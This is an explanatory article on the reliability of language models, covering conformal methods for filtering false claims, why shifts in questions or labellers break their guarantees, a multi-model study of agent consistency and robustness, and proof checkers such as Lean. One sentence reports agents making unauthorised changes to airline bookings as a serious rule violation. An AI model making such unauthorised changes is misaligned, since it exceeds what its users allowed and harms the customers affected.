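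Conformal methods from 2026 give different guarantees under similar names. *IntroConformal* (2026), which covers image descriptions, limits the expected share of false claims among those it keeps. With a 10% limit, an answer with 20 claims could regularly contain two false ones, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto's target at the same level allows only one answer in ten to contain any false claim. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) adjusts the threshold to each prompt, but guarantees only that a set of answers includes at least one correct one. That would help a researcher who can test several candidates, but not a patient who is given three different doses and can't tell which is right.

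Reasoning needs a further change, because deleting a step can leave the next one unsupported. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a method that keeps a step only if it also keeps the steps it depends on. This requires a map of the dependencies, and one may not exist.

### How new questions break the guarantee

The symmetry argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that the 100 calibration questions and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. A developer can arrange this in an experiment by splitting one dataset at random, but users don't choose their questions that way.

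A change in the mix of subjects is the clearest violation. In the example above, if obscure subjects grew from a fifth of the questions to half, the share of answers without errors would fall from 90% to 82.5%. The software would give no warning, because it has no data on which new answers are false.

New phrasing can have the same effect even if the subjects stay the same, because a paraphrase or a typing error changes the model's internal state, which can change its confidence scores. Suppose doctors wrote the calibration questions, and the software removes claims that score below 0.8. If a false claim scores 0.75 when a doctor asks and 0.85 when a patient asks the same thing in everyday words, only the patient sees it. A developer would need to calibrate on questions from real users, and recalibrate whenever the users or the model change.

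The guarantee also depends on who labelled the calibration claims as true or false. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims themselves using Google and accepted subjective statements as well as factual ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) uses a small model, GPT-5 nano, to label claims. If some labels are wrong, the 90% is the chance that the labeller would accept every remaining claim, which may differ from the chance that they are all true.

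### Does reliability rise with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 165 GAIA tasks and on 26 customer-service tasks for an airline. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, simulated faults in the tools, and asked for the confidence ratings described above. From the results they calculated 12 measures, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

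One measure of an agent's consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three runs out of five. Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time can differ in consistency. If one always fails the same fifth of the tasks and always succeeds on the rest, its consistency is 1. If the other has an 80% chance of success on every task, its consistency is 0.36. A company could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it couldn't do this with the second, which might fail on any task.

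They measure robustness to wording as accuracy on reworded instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Their overall measure of predictability is 1 minus the Brier score.

Over the two years, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Consistency of outcomes stayed low, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many still did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Serious rule violations, such as unauthorised changes to a booking, became rarer.

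One objection is that reliability will follow from accuracy, since a model that is always right is also consistent and can safely state 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are far from it. The objection is somewhat persuasive for simple factual questions, on which the best models now make few errors, but much less so for long tasks.

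The study covers only two benchmarks, one of them very small, and no models released since the summer of 2026. It also tests agents that carry out tasks, so its scores can't show how stable a chatbot's factual answers are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also cautions that rankings of agents can change with the sample of tasks and the judge. The study is still good evidence that a rise in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a system has become more predictable.

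### Tasks with a checker

How reliable a system needs to be depends partly on how its output is used. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because programmers review the code before using it. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as an assistant but is unacceptable if it acts alone.

In some fields, a program can review a model's answers. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. If a model's attempts at a proof succeed only 1% of the time, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one valid proof, and the checker will accept it and reject the invalid ones. A mathematician can rely on the result without knowing the model's error rate or trusting its confidence.

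This works only because the checker hardly ever accepts a false proof. If 100 out of 10,000 attempts were right, a checker that accepted every right attempt but also 1% of the wrong ones would accept 100 right attempts and 99 wrong ones. Only about half of the accepted results would be right. Software tests are often checkers of this kind, since a program can pass them all and still fail on an untested case.

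Even a perfect proof checker verifies only the formal statement it receives. If a model translates a question about all whole numbers into a statement about positive ones, the proof can be valid and still not answer the question. Someone has to read the formal statement to confirm that it matches the question, though this is usually much less work than reading the proof.

No software can verify answers to open factual questions the way Lean verifies mathematical proofs, because whether a date or a dose is right depends on the world, not on rules of inference. Software can check only parts of these answers, such as whether a cited court case or programming package exists.
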